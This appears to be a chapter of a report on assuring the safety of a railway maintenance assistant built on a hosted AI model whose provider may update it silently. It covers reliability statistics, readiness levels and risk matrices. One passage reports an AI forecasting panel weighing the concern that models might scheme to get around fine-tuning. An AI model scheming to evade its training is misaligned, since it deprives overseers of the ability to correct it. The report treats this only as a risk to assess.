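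The 95 per cent confidence here means that if the true failure rate were above 0.0001, a run of 30,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.0001, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before starting.

A limit per trial also differs from a limit per year. If each trial is one schedule and a railway drafts 1,000 schedules a year, a rate of 0.0001 per schedule would allow about one dangerous schedule every ten years before any other safeguard acts. To support a yearly limit of 0.0001 from operating experience alone, the railway would need 30,000 years without an accident.

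The trials have to resemble real use too. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports 99 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This holds only if the testers recognise every failure and each kind of demand turns up as often in the test as in service. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A log of the ranking program's errors, for example, should separate minor defects marked urgent, which waste a crew's night, from urgent defects marked minor, which could derail a train.

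This calculation applies only to the version that the integrator tested, because it assumes that future results come from the same distribution as the trial results. A supplier can replace that version to cut costs, answer a competitor or obey a government, and the integrator's trials contain no information about those decisions. Even 30,000 trials without an error put no upper limit on the error rate of the next version.

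The integrator might count each update as a trial. If ten updates in a row have caused no harm, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 26 per cent on the chance that the next one will. (This figure comes from the full formula, because the shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials.) Even that weak limit assumes that the next update will resemble the last ten, which the supplier has not promised.

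### Calculating with partial knowledge

The decomposition needs limits, but an ordinary probability is a single number. Someone who assigns an assumption a probability of 0.99 usually hasn't measured anything that precisely. Several methods, each requiring different inputs, let an assessor supply less than a full set of probabilities, but none can produce a limit without evidence for one.

*Probability intervals* need a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. For the assistant, the chance that all three assumptions hold lies between 0.97 and 1, the risk when they hold lies between 0 and 0.00001, and the risk when they don't lies between 0 and 1. The overall risk is then between 0 and about 0.03. The width of this interval shows how little the integrator knows, which is useful to a regulator but may frustrate a manager who must decide whether to launch.

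*Belief functions*, also known as Dempster-Shafer theory, let an assessor leave part of the evidence uncommitted. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a report on their method for building and challenging safety arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain the idea with a signal light seen through a noisy sensor. The assessor divides a total weight of 1 among the colours and combinations of colours. Suppose 0.6 goes to red, 0.1 to yellow, 0.2 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "could be any colour". The *belief* in red is 0.6, because only that much of the evidence supports red alone. Its *plausibility* is 0.9, because only the 0.1 assigned to yellow counts against red.

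For the assistant, an audit of the suppliers might justify a weight of 0.97 on "the assumptions hold", with the other 0.03 left uncommitted. The belief that an assumption will fail is then 0, and the plausibility of failure is 0.03. If 0.97 were an ordinary probability, the other 0.03 would have to be assigned to failure, as if there were evidence for it. Leaving the 0.03 uncommitted doesn't lower the limit on the risk, but it records more accurately where that limit comes from.

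The method is less safe when an assessor combines several sources, because the usual rule treats them as independent. If two reports each give a weight of 0.9 to "the model has not changed", the rule combines them into 0.99. If both reports repeated the same statement by the provider, the combined weight should stay at 0.9. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for putting numbers on confidence in safety arguments, about half of them based on belief functions or similar methods, and found examples with implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby think belief functions are poorly suited to their own method, in which assessors check the logic of an argument before they calculate anything.

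*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to justify only one statement of confidence before the test, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000". Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete description of the assessor's beliefs, called a prior, and updates it with test results. Few people could justify a complete prior for something as obscure as a failure rate. In the conservative method, the assessor uses whichever prior fits the statement and gives the worst answer.

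Suppose the assessor has a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most *g*, and wants to claim that it is below a higher limit *p*. After *n* failure-free trials, the confidence in that claim is at least

θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

This comes from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, simplified here for the case with no failures. The worst case puts all of the assessor's remaining doubt at the limit, where failure-free trials remove it most slowly. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the rate is 1 in 100,000 or lower, the integrator would need about 8,300 trials to be 95 per cent confident in a limit of 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, the integrator would need about 57,000.

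Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. A widely cited study by RAND, an American research organisation, had calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was as safe as human drivers. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if there is 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than humans, and 476 million if that confidence is only 10 per cent. Prior confidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but someone has to justify it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

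Zhao and colleagues also asked how much such evidence still counts after an update. If the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million more, well over twice what the old version needed. This is partly because the strong prior confidence applied to the old version, while the assessor believes only that the new one is probably no worse. Below a certain level of confidence, the method gives no assurance.

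Safety evidence also counts for less when the setting changes, even if the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) imagine a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Weather and traffic data could support the assessor's confidence. The integrator has no comparable data about a model that its provider has not yet released, and would have to get its confidence from the provider.

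### A panel of language models

Somebody has to supply the figure of 0.99 for each assumption, and experts often disagree. The Delphi method is a common way to combine their judgements. Each expert on a panel gives an estimate, reads a summary of everyone's answers, and revises their own. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues proposed replacing the human experts with language models.

Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each estimated the probability of an event. The copies were assigned 40 roles, such as economist or technology futurist. If their estimates were too far apart, the copies were given the results and produced new estimates, for up to five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

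The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. It also gave less extreme probabilities. The humans had an advantage because their final forecasts could use several months of later news.

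The team then asked the panel about eight concerns with a published safety case template for cyber misuse. The panel judged seven of them 62 to 73 per cent likely to be justified, including the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut down a system. It gave a likelihood of 19 per cent to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When the team repeated the procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

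This consistency is attractive because a reviewer can rerun the panel and check the figure. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and the same gaps in it, whatever job titles they are given, so they can agree because they share a mistake. Giving more weight to steady answers could make this worse, since a copy may repeat its answer even when there is good reason to change it.

The test also covered ordinary events, and the integrator needs figures for rare ones. If a forecaster gave 100 different events a negligible chance and none of them happened, that would show only that such events occur less than about 3 per cent of the time. A hundred questions are therefore too few to show whether the panel can distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, and a newer panel might forecast better, but it would still lack access to what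 a provider had privately decided to do next month. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts with recent information, which would help most if some of them worked for the supplier.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Some engineers would rather not give such risks a number. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) point out that a number does not show how it was reached. In a formula, a 0.99 based on thousands of tests looks the same as a 0.99 guessed in a meeting. Most of the team works for DNV, a Norwegian company that checks the safety of industrial systems.

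They propose marking each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and an uncertain claim makes whatever depends on it uncertain too. In their example, an AI tool that looks for cracks in photographs matches human experts on a set of test images. But nobody has settled whether experts who inspect the structure in person would find cracks that no photograph shows, so the claim that the tool is as good as an expert's inspection remains uncertain.

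Under their rules, the integrator could treat the hosted model's stability as an assumption only if it had a reliable way to enforce that stability or to detect and respond to changes, or if it could reasonably demand that someone else control it. Otherwise the top-level claim would be uncertain, and they think nobody should accept such an argument. This approach prevents false precision but loses information, because an assumption the integrator is 99 per cent sure of could get the same label as one it has never looked into. The team has not yet tried the method on a real case.

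People who favour numbers reply that words can hide just as much. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when American decision-makers understood "fair chance" differently. They also give an example against their own position. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, its engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk figures that were far too low.

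*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk that discusses AI, draws a different lesson from Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever someone has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. Similarly, in engineering, a 2024 paper by Bishop and colleagues argues that decision-makers lose a basic check for errors if the calculation in a safety case leaves out doubts about the case itself.

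The objections are strongest against estimates presented as measurements. A limit of 0.03 is easier to defend, provided the safety case shows that the 0.00001 came from tests, the 0.99 from judgement, and the 1 from having no evidence. A reader can then dispute any of these numbers. Developers will be tempted to replace the 1, which looks alarming, with something like 0.01, which looks reasonable. That would cut the limit from 0.03 to about 0.0003 with no new evidence about the hosted model.

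## Do technology readiness levels show whether a component can be relied on?

When engineers have no failure rate for a component, they often judge it by how far its development and testing have progressed. The usual measure is a technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 for an idea on paper to 9 for a product with a record of successful use. A level describes past demonstrations, and the provider can replace the hosted model after them. If the integrator writes "level 9" in its safety case because it can barely justify a probability of 0.99, the rating may no longer apply to the model it is using.

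### The nine levels

A NASA researcher devised the first, seven-level version of the scale in 1974, and NASA published the nine-level version in 1995. The US Department of Defense has required the scale in new procurement programmes since 2001, according to *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015). Oil companies, carmakers and research funders have since adopted it.

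The definitions below follow the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, wrote for federal agencies. In the hypothetical examples, the integrator develops its own program for ranking defect reports.

| Level | What someone has demonstrated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle | A published paper shows that software can sort short texts by urgency |
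| 2 | A possible application | A study proposes sorting defect reports |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Rough code sorts a few reports in the laboratory |
| 4 | A component that works in the laboratory | A standalone prototype sorts a representative set of old reports |
| 5 | A component that works in a relevant environment | The prototype runs with the assistant's other parts in a simulated depot |
| 6 | A prototype system in a relevant environment | A nearly final version runs in the simulated depot |
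| 7 | A prototype system in real conditions | That version runs at a working depot |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by testing | The final version passes tests across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | The finished system, proven in use | Service records confirm that it works |

A technology moves up the readiness levels as the tested version gets closer to the final product and the test conditions get closer to real use. A "relevant environment" only has to reproduce the most important and most stressful parts of real use. GAO usually wants a technology at level 7 before anyone builds it into a larger system. It accepts level 6 for spacecraft because testing a prototype in space is often impractical.

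### How an assessment works

GAO divides a readiness assessment into five steps. The programme's manager first writes a plan that sets the definitions and the standard of evidence. The manager also recruits a team of experts, usually three to five, from outside the programme. The team then identifies the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. The hosted model would qualify even if thousands of companies already used it, because reading one railway's defect reports is a new use.

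In the third step the team reads test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests and gives each critical technology a level. If the evidence is insufficient, the team asks for more and may conclude that it cannot assign a level. When it rates several technologies as a group, the group gets the level of its least mature member. The team then writes a report, which includes any dissenting views and a written response from management. Finally, the programme's managers decide how to handle the immature technologies, for example by switching to a backup.

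When development of the US Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft began, none of its four critical technologies was mature, but the programme had named a mature backup for each. A 2006 assessment found the four still immature, and the programme changed its plans for all of them. The contract still cost $1.2 billion more than planned. GAO thinks the assessment probably revealed the risks early enough to limit the damage, though nobody can say what the original technologies would have cost.

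GAO says that a readiness assessment does not measure risk. It can reveal a gap, such as missing performance data, which a separate risk assessment has to examine. GAO also calls each rating a snapshot. There is no standard for how long a rating stays valid, but the experts GAO consulted estimated one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

### Maturity, cost and delay

Most of the evidence that readiness levels matter comes from large American defence programmes. When the Army's Comanche helicopter entered development, two of its main technologies were at level 5 and three at level 3. Its costs later grew by 101 per cent and its schedule slipped by 120 per cent. A Hughes satellite with a new solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with new controls at level 8 had no overruns. GAO cautions that the Army also changed Comanche's scope, funding and pace, so immature technology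 was only one cause.

Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 defence programmes. Programmes whose technologies had reached readiness level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by an average of 32 per cent and delays averaged 20 months.

Future Combat Systems was a much larger failure. The Army planned 14 weapon systems joined by an information network. After five years and $12 billion, the programme was halfway through its development schedule, and 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. It ended in 2011. GAO blames its acquisition strategy, its cost and weak oversight, as well as the immature technologies.

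Some ratings turn out to be too high. NPOESS, a joint military and civilian weather satellite programme, began with only one of its 14 critical technologies mature, and further testing showed one technology was less mature than the programme had believed. On the Crusader artillery system, the Army overestimated the maturity of critical technologies and left some off its list. The Defense Department thought this was partly because the Army had worked with the technologies for so long. An integrator that has used the same hosted model for a year could easily leave it off its own list for the same reason.

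These figures don't prove that immature technology caused the overruns, because programmes that start with it may also be more ambitious or less well managed. Another study that Olechowski and colleagues cite found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and either the programme's performance or the system's quality. So the technology's maturity may matter even if formally assessing it makes little difference. The larger problem for a safety case is that the overrun figures measure money and time, and a programme could finish on schedule and still deliver something dangerous.

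### What the scale's users complain about

For *Technology readiness levels* (2020), Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues interviewed 19 people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP, Bombardier and Google, and sorted their complaints into 15 problems. Seven concerned the complexity of the whole system, six planning and reviews, and two the validity of the rating itself, which users found subjective and imprecise. In a follow-up survey, the team asked users of the scale to pick out the most and least serious problems, and those of system complexity came out as the most critical.

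The main difficulty is that a level describes one component, while many failures happen where components meet. A technology manager at BP said many of the big mistakes he had seen in 18 years came from poor management of interfaces. A consultant in the same industry said assessors typically rate each piece of equipment separately, and two pieces often turn out not to fit together. An engineer at the power equipment maker Alstom did not want to give any technology a high level until it "integrates with what's around it", but his company had not found a formal way to apply this rule.

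All 19 interviewees worked with hardware, including seven from oil and gas and two at Google who developed consumer electronics, so the study contains no direct evidence about software. But the complaint about interfaces fits the maintenance assistant well, since its search tool could pass an outdated manual to the hosted model.

Malas, Nolte and Jackson (2011) described similar limits in *Limitations of Readiness Levels*, a set of US Air Force slides for an engineering conference. They warned that the levels tend to overestimate maturity, and pointed out that a level does not show how hard the next one will be to reach or whether a technology is about to become obsolete. They regarded the levels as useful for setting milestones and avoiding misunderstandings between developers and users, but not for prediction. An integrator that relies on a hosted model needs a prediction, because its safety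 case covers next year's schedules.

### Why nobody should average the levels

Averaging the readiness levels of a system's components to get a single number for the whole system isn't justified, because the levels form an *ordinal scale*, which gives an order but no distances. Level 7 is further along than level 5, and level 5 is further along than level 3, but nothing in the definitions makes the two steps equal.

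Technology readiness levels convey only an order, so which of two designs has the higher average level can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one design has parts at levels 9 and 3, and another has two parts at level 5. The averages are 6 and 5, so the first design looks readier. NASA could have kept the same order but numbered levels 3, 5 and 9 as 1, 7 and 9. The averages would then be 5 and 7, and the second design would look readier.

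GAO's rule of taking the lowest level doesn't have this problem. The second design ranks higher under both sets of labels because its least mature part is more mature than the first design's least mature part. But the rule gives level 9 to a pair of level 9 parts that have never worked together, and it lets a trivial immature part, such as a new colour scheme for the planner's screen, set the rating of the whole system.

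Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a more elaborate measure, the *system readiness level*, in 2006. Assessors rate each connection between two components on a separate nine-level scale of integration readiness. A formula then combines all the ratings into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the hosted model is at level 9, the search tool is at level 6, and the connection between them is at level 3. Dividing each by 9 gives 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The model's score is its own level plus the search tool's level multiplied by the connection, divided by two because there are two terms:

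(1 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 2 ≈ 0.61

The search tool's score is (0.67 + 0.33 × 1) / 2 = 0.50. The system's readiness is the average of the two scores, about 0.56.

The System Readiness Level formula treats a level 3 connection as one third of a perfect one, although the levels only rank connections. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) calls such operations on ordinal data "meaningless" and the resulting number potentially misleading. Several major defence programmes had already adopted the measure, in his view without adequate scrutiny. He thinks valid qualitative methods can do the same job, though he admits their usefulness is limited. For large projects, he wants a sound quantitative assessment of technical, cost and schedule risk.

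GAO is more favourable. It reported in 2020 that development programmes had successfully used an improved version of the method, though that version had a shorter record than the original levels. A team may well benefit from listing and inspecting every connection in its system, but it can do that without calculating the 0.56.

### Readiness levels for machine learning

GAO acknowledges that the levels are harder to apply to software, which has no physical properties to inspect. It also warns that reused code or a modified commercial product can be effectively new. Machine learning adds another difficulty because a system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code.

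A team from technology companies, universities and NASA adapted the scale to deal with this. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, thought the full spacecraft process would be overkill for most software, but that developers often skipped essential steps. Their scale runs from 0 to 9:

- At levels 0 to 2, researchers work out the theory and test it on sample or simulated data.
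- At levels 3 and 4, they write sturdier code and try it on real data from a possible use.
- At levels 5 and 6, the work passes to a product team, which brings the code up to the standard that customers need.
- At level 7, engineers connect it to existing systems, and at level 8 they test the final form under expected conditions.
- At level 9, the system is in service and its developers monitor it.

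Each level ends with a review, and the reviewers change as the work matures. A single lead researcher can approve level 0. At level 8, a panel representing everyone with a stake in the product decides whether to release it. A system made of many parts takes the level of its lowest-rated part, as under GAO's rule for groups.

A document called a TRL card accompanies the technology from level to level. The paper's sample card describes a level 4 tool that helps doctors find cancer in images of brain tissue. According to the card, the tool assumes that all images come from exactly the same sensor, and changing the image source requires retraining the whole model. A human expert must stay involved, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. The limits listed on a card are often more useful than the readiness level. A card for the hosted model would have to state that the model in service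 is the one the integrator tested.

Separate *data readiness levels* exist but do not use the 1 to 9 scale. Lavin and colleagues instead build data requirements into the main levels. Made-up data is enough at level 1, but a team needs real, representative data by level 4 and, before release, software that automatically records what the incoming data looks like. These rules would push the integrator to check the vendor's labels against real defect reports early. They might not expose a few planted errors in a large delivery, because the data could still look normal overall.

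Unlike most readiness scales, this one has an explicit process for returning to an earlier level, which the team calls a *switchback*. If developers change any component of a system in service, they must take it back to level 7 or earlier and repeat the reviews from there.

The evidence for the method consists of worked examples, mostly from projects that team members had helped build. They include a recycling app, a meteor detector and a medical diagnosis model. The team reports that the process caught problems early, but it didn't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use the method. Some of the method's arithmetic is also doubtful. For each requirement, developers multiply the probability of failure by the component's value, a whole number from 1 to 10. If those values only rank the components, the products are as arbitrary as an average of readiness levels, a flaw that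 risk matrices often share. The integrator also wouldn't know the probability of failure for the next version of a hosted model.

### Readiness and trust in space

A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, designed a scale for spacecraft that make some decisions without a human controller. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) gives separate ratings for readiness and trust, each from 1 to 9.

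The readiness levels cover how well testers have shown that the system behaves correctly, how realistic its setting has been, how finished the software is, and how well it works with its operators. The trust levels record who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At level 1, only the designer has to be satisfied. Testers must also be satisfied at level 3, and operators at level 5. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators, including in conditions known to cause errors.

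The two ratings are most useful when they differ, because they then reveal problems that a single readiness level would hide. When trust is high but readiness is low, operators are overconfident and may rely on the system in situations it cannot handle. They may also refuse to use a system that works if readiness is high but trust is low.

Hobbs and colleagues present the scale as a starting point for discussion, and it needs more work. The requirement for finished software at level 7 has exactly the same wording as the one at level 3 and calls only for "early prototypes", although level 6 already requires code that meets every flight standard.

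The later Transition Maturity Framework combines technology readiness with four other kinds of readiness (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). Its creators wanted to include the needs of military operators and of the staff who write requirements, which older scales did not fully capture. It is for defence technology in general and is not specific to AI.

### After a silent update

Suppose the assistant has drafted 1,000 schedules over a year, none of them dangerous, and the hosted model is rated level 9 on all three scales. The provider then updates the model without notice, and the new version misreads the abbreviation for a cracked rail.

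GAO says in its guide that a changed component may warrant a new assessment, and "Has the technology been modified?" is one of the questions it suggests for identifying critical technologies. But the model stays at level 9 in the report until somebody orders a new assessment, and only the provider knows that there is a reason to order one. GAO describes failure to pass on news of changes as the most common pitfall, particularly when different organisations develop a technology and the system around it in parallel. Those organisations at least share a programme, whereas the model's provider may not know that the railway exists.

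Having readiness ratings expire after one to six months would not help much. Chauvin and colleagues measured an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a hosted model has about a 7 per cent chance of changing within one month and a 35 per cent chance within six. Many of those changes would be harmless, but the rating would no longer describe the model in service.

The answer is clearer on the machine learning scale. The hosted model drops to level 7 or below, and so does the whole assistant, because a system takes the level of its lowest part. However, Lavin and colleagues introduce the rule while discussing a team's improvements to its own product. Such a team knows about the change in advance and can keep the old version running during the new reviews. The integrator may get no warning of the update, and until it notices, it will go on treating a level 7 product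 as level 9. It may also have no old version to return to, in which case it would have to choose between the planners' manual procedure and a model that has not passed its reviews.

The integrator may notice the error. Lavin and colleagues recommend comparing each model with its successors on a fixed "golden dataset" and monitoring models continuously in service. The next comparison will reveal the error if the dataset includes the abbreviation for a cracked rail. Otherwise, the new model may score better than the old one despite the error.

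On the space scale, a level 9 system must also be continuously monitored for odd behaviour, and it may have a separate safety system that could step in and limit the harm even if nobody knew about the update. But the definitions include no rule for taking a level away. According to Hobbs and colleagues, NASA qualifies a design once, however many copies it builds, "as long as the design does not change". An update to a hosted model breaks that condition, even if the railway has done nothing.

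The planners' trust would fall more slowly than the assistant's readiness, because their trust comes from a year of using the old version and they have no reason to revise it immediately. The assistant would therefore move straight into the overconfident corner of the scale. Hobbs and colleagues also cite research in which operators with a heavy workload relied on automation even when they did not trust it. This weakens the claim that planners read and correct every schedule, especially in a busy week.

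### Maturity and harm

Even without an update, level 9 would not show that the assistant is safe enough. By the rule of three, a year of 1,000 schedules without a dangerous error is still consistent with a rate of up to three such errors a year. The assistant could fairly be called "proven in successful operations" even though its record falls far short of supporting a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. GAO asks for enough repeated tests to reach statistical significance, but the level does not record how many tests were run or what failure rate they rule out.

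A level also doesn't measure how much harm a failure could cause. The level 9 model that reads reports of cracked rails can contribute to a derailment, while a level 4 feature that suggests the order of items on a planner's screen can do little damage. The model's maturity may even increase the danger, because operators give more work to a product with a good record and check it less.

For these reasons, a readiness level cannot replace an estimate of how likely an assumption is to fail or of the harm that follows if it does, and the integrator needs both. It can support the narrower claim that a particular version worked under particular conditions. That claim is useful because a reviewer should worry more about a model that has never run outside a laboratory than about one that has run at a depot.

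### What a usable rating would need

Most parts of a better rating already appear in one scale or another, but no single scale has them all. The entry below is an invented example for the hosted model.

| Part of the rating | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The provider's dated version, the host that runs it, its settings and its standing instructions |
| Context | Drafting schedules from English-language defect reports on suburban lines, with the fixed rules switched on |
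| Evidence | Level 7: a trial at two depots produced 2,000 schedules and no dangerous errors, which gives an upper limit of 0.0015 per schedule |
| Expiry | Three weeks after the model last passed the fixed tests |
| Loss of the level | No rating once the provider announces a change, the host changes or the fixed tests give different results |
| Owner | A named engineer with the authority to switch the assistant off |

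The entry ends in "no rating" because a lower number would imply that someone had demonstrated the new version at that level for this use, and nobody has. GAO already lets assessors decline to rate a technology when the evidence is inadequate. An engineer who sees "level 7" may assume that a few more tests will be enough, while "no rating" shows that the old results may not apply.

The integrator can set the expiry date from how often the component changes. If every change to the hosted model mattered, and changes came at the average rate of 0.86 a year, the rating would have to expire after about two days to keep the chance that it was out of date below 1 in 200. If only one change in ten affected the product, the rating could last three weeks. The one-in-ten figure is a guess that the integrator would have to defend. Even if it were correct, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of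 a harmful change during the year. An expiry date only limits how long the integrator relies on a rating that is no longer true, and an accident such as a derailment could happen before the rating expires.

A model can lose its readiness level promptly only if someone detects that it has changed, so the integrator might do better to rate its alarm for such changes than to rate the model. It could secretly swap in a different model at a test depot and check whether the fixed tests detect the swap and whether the planners return to their manual procedure in time. It can repeat this demonstration in real conditions whenever it likes, without the provider's help. The result would also hold up better after the next update than any rating of the model, although it would cover only the kinds of change the integrator had thought to try.

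## Can a risk register hold risks that nobody can measure or control?

A readiness level does not show how likely a component is to fail or how much harm would follow. Companies usually record both in a risk register, which lists the risks they have identified and gives each one an owner, a rating and planned actions. The integrator's register would probably have dozens of entries. An ordinary one for the hosted model might look like this:

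| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The hosted model misreads a report of a cracked rail, so the assistant postpones an urgent repair |
| Cause | The provider changes the model |
| Worst credible outcome | A train derails |
| Existing controls | Fixed rules in the integrator's code; planners read each schedule |
| Likelihood | 1 out of 5 (rare, at most 1 per cent a year) |
| Consequence | 5 out of 5 (catastrophic) |
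| Score | 5 out of 25 (green) |
| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Planned action | Rerun the fixed tests every month |
| Status | Open, next review in March |

The score comes from a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of consequence along the other. People at a risk workshop choose one band from each side, multiply the two band numbers and look up the colour of the cell. Green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means someone should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means someone must reduce it.

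The workshop had some reason to choose a likelihood of 1. The lowest limit the integrator could defend for the hosted model was 1 in 100 a year, which just fits into the bottom band. But the target for the whole assistant is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the matrix gives a green 5 both to a risk that meets the target and to one that may be a hundred times too high.

Narrower bands would solve that problem, but not if the integrator could no longer justify the 1 in 100. It would then have no upper limit on the likelihood, and no cell in the matrix represents that. The four lower bands all imply a limit and the top band implies that a derailment is likely, but the evidence supports neither. An accurate plot would shade all five likelihood cells, with scores from 5 to 25 and colours from green to red.

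### Owners and records

The other fields in the entry are more useful than the score. The head of engineering has to answer for the hosted model at the next review and cannot assume a colleague is dealing with it. A successor can read what the previous head of engineering knew and decided.

Defence projects keep a similar document called a hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires the log to describe the system and its scope of use, and to show "what decisions were taken, when and why". For each hazard, the log either recommends further action or formally records that someone has accepted the remaining risk, and why reducing it further would not be reasonably practicable. A regulator or accident investigator can then check who accepted a risk and why.

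An entry in a risk register doesn't need a number, so the register works for risks that nobody can measure. It works less well for risks that somebody else controls. The head of engineering can rerun tests or switch the assistant off, but cannot stop the provider from changing the model. A manager who sees a named owner and a planned action in the register may still conclude that the company has the risk under control.

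### How a matrix gets the order wrong

National and international standards had helped to spread risk matrices, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

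Three invented problems, placed on a matrix with bands 0.2 wide, show how this happens. Values up to 0.2 fall into band 1, values between 0.2 and 0.4 into band 2, and so on. Loss is a fraction of the worst possible loss, and expected loss is probability multiplied by loss.

| Problem | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed repair | 0.19 | 0.39 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.074 |
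| Duplicate booking | 0.21 | 0.01 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.002 |
| Wrong spare part | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.044 |

The postponed repair and the duplicate booking both score 2, although the expected loss from the postponed repair is about 35 times as high. The wrong spare part scores twice as high as the postponed repair, but its expected loss is 40 per cent lower. If the probability of a postponed repair rose from 0.19 to 0.21, it would cross a boundary and the score would double, while the expected loss would rise by about a tenth.

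The same thing can happen far from any boundary. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the standard rates each one-ounce spill as negligible, so the first leak comes out as a medium risk and the second as a high one.

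Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more severe risks are less frequent. Suppose a matrix divides probability and loss into low and high bands at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is low on both, so it gets the lowest rating, although its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.05 gets a higher rating, although its expected loss is only 0.035. Whenever two of these risks get different ratings, the one rated higher has the lower expected loss, so a manager would do better to toss a coin. Railway hazards often follow this pattern, since minor scheduling errors are common and derailments are rare.

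### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

Published examples also have these faults. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil-industry papers that recommended risk matrices as best practice and included an example. Most of the papers had inconsistent colouring, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

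Five of the papers gave the worst risks the lowest numbers, while the other 25 gave them the highest. This choice can reverse the ranking of two risks. On a five-by-five matrix where 5 is worst, a risk with the highest likelihood and the lowest consequence scores 5 × 1 = 5. A risk in the middle of both scales scores 3 × 3 = 9, so it ranks as worse. If 1 is worst, the two risks still score 5 and 9, but the first ranks as worse because lower scores are now worse. The ranking can reverse because the band numbers, like readiness levels, give only an order.

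The review also describes a matrix whose top band holds every loss above $20 million. A loss just over that amount would get the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout cost BP.

Thomas and his colleagues found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. Their review shows that the industry's own examples of good practice are inconsistent, but not how much harm this has done, because they did not measure anyone's decisions.

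### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts that Cox's criticisms are true but thinks most of them matter only when a company uses a matrix by itself. He helped build risk-assessment software, so he has a stake in the question. He argues that the discussion in a workshop is sometimes more useful than the rating it produces. He also thinks that if a risk is among a company's top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth.

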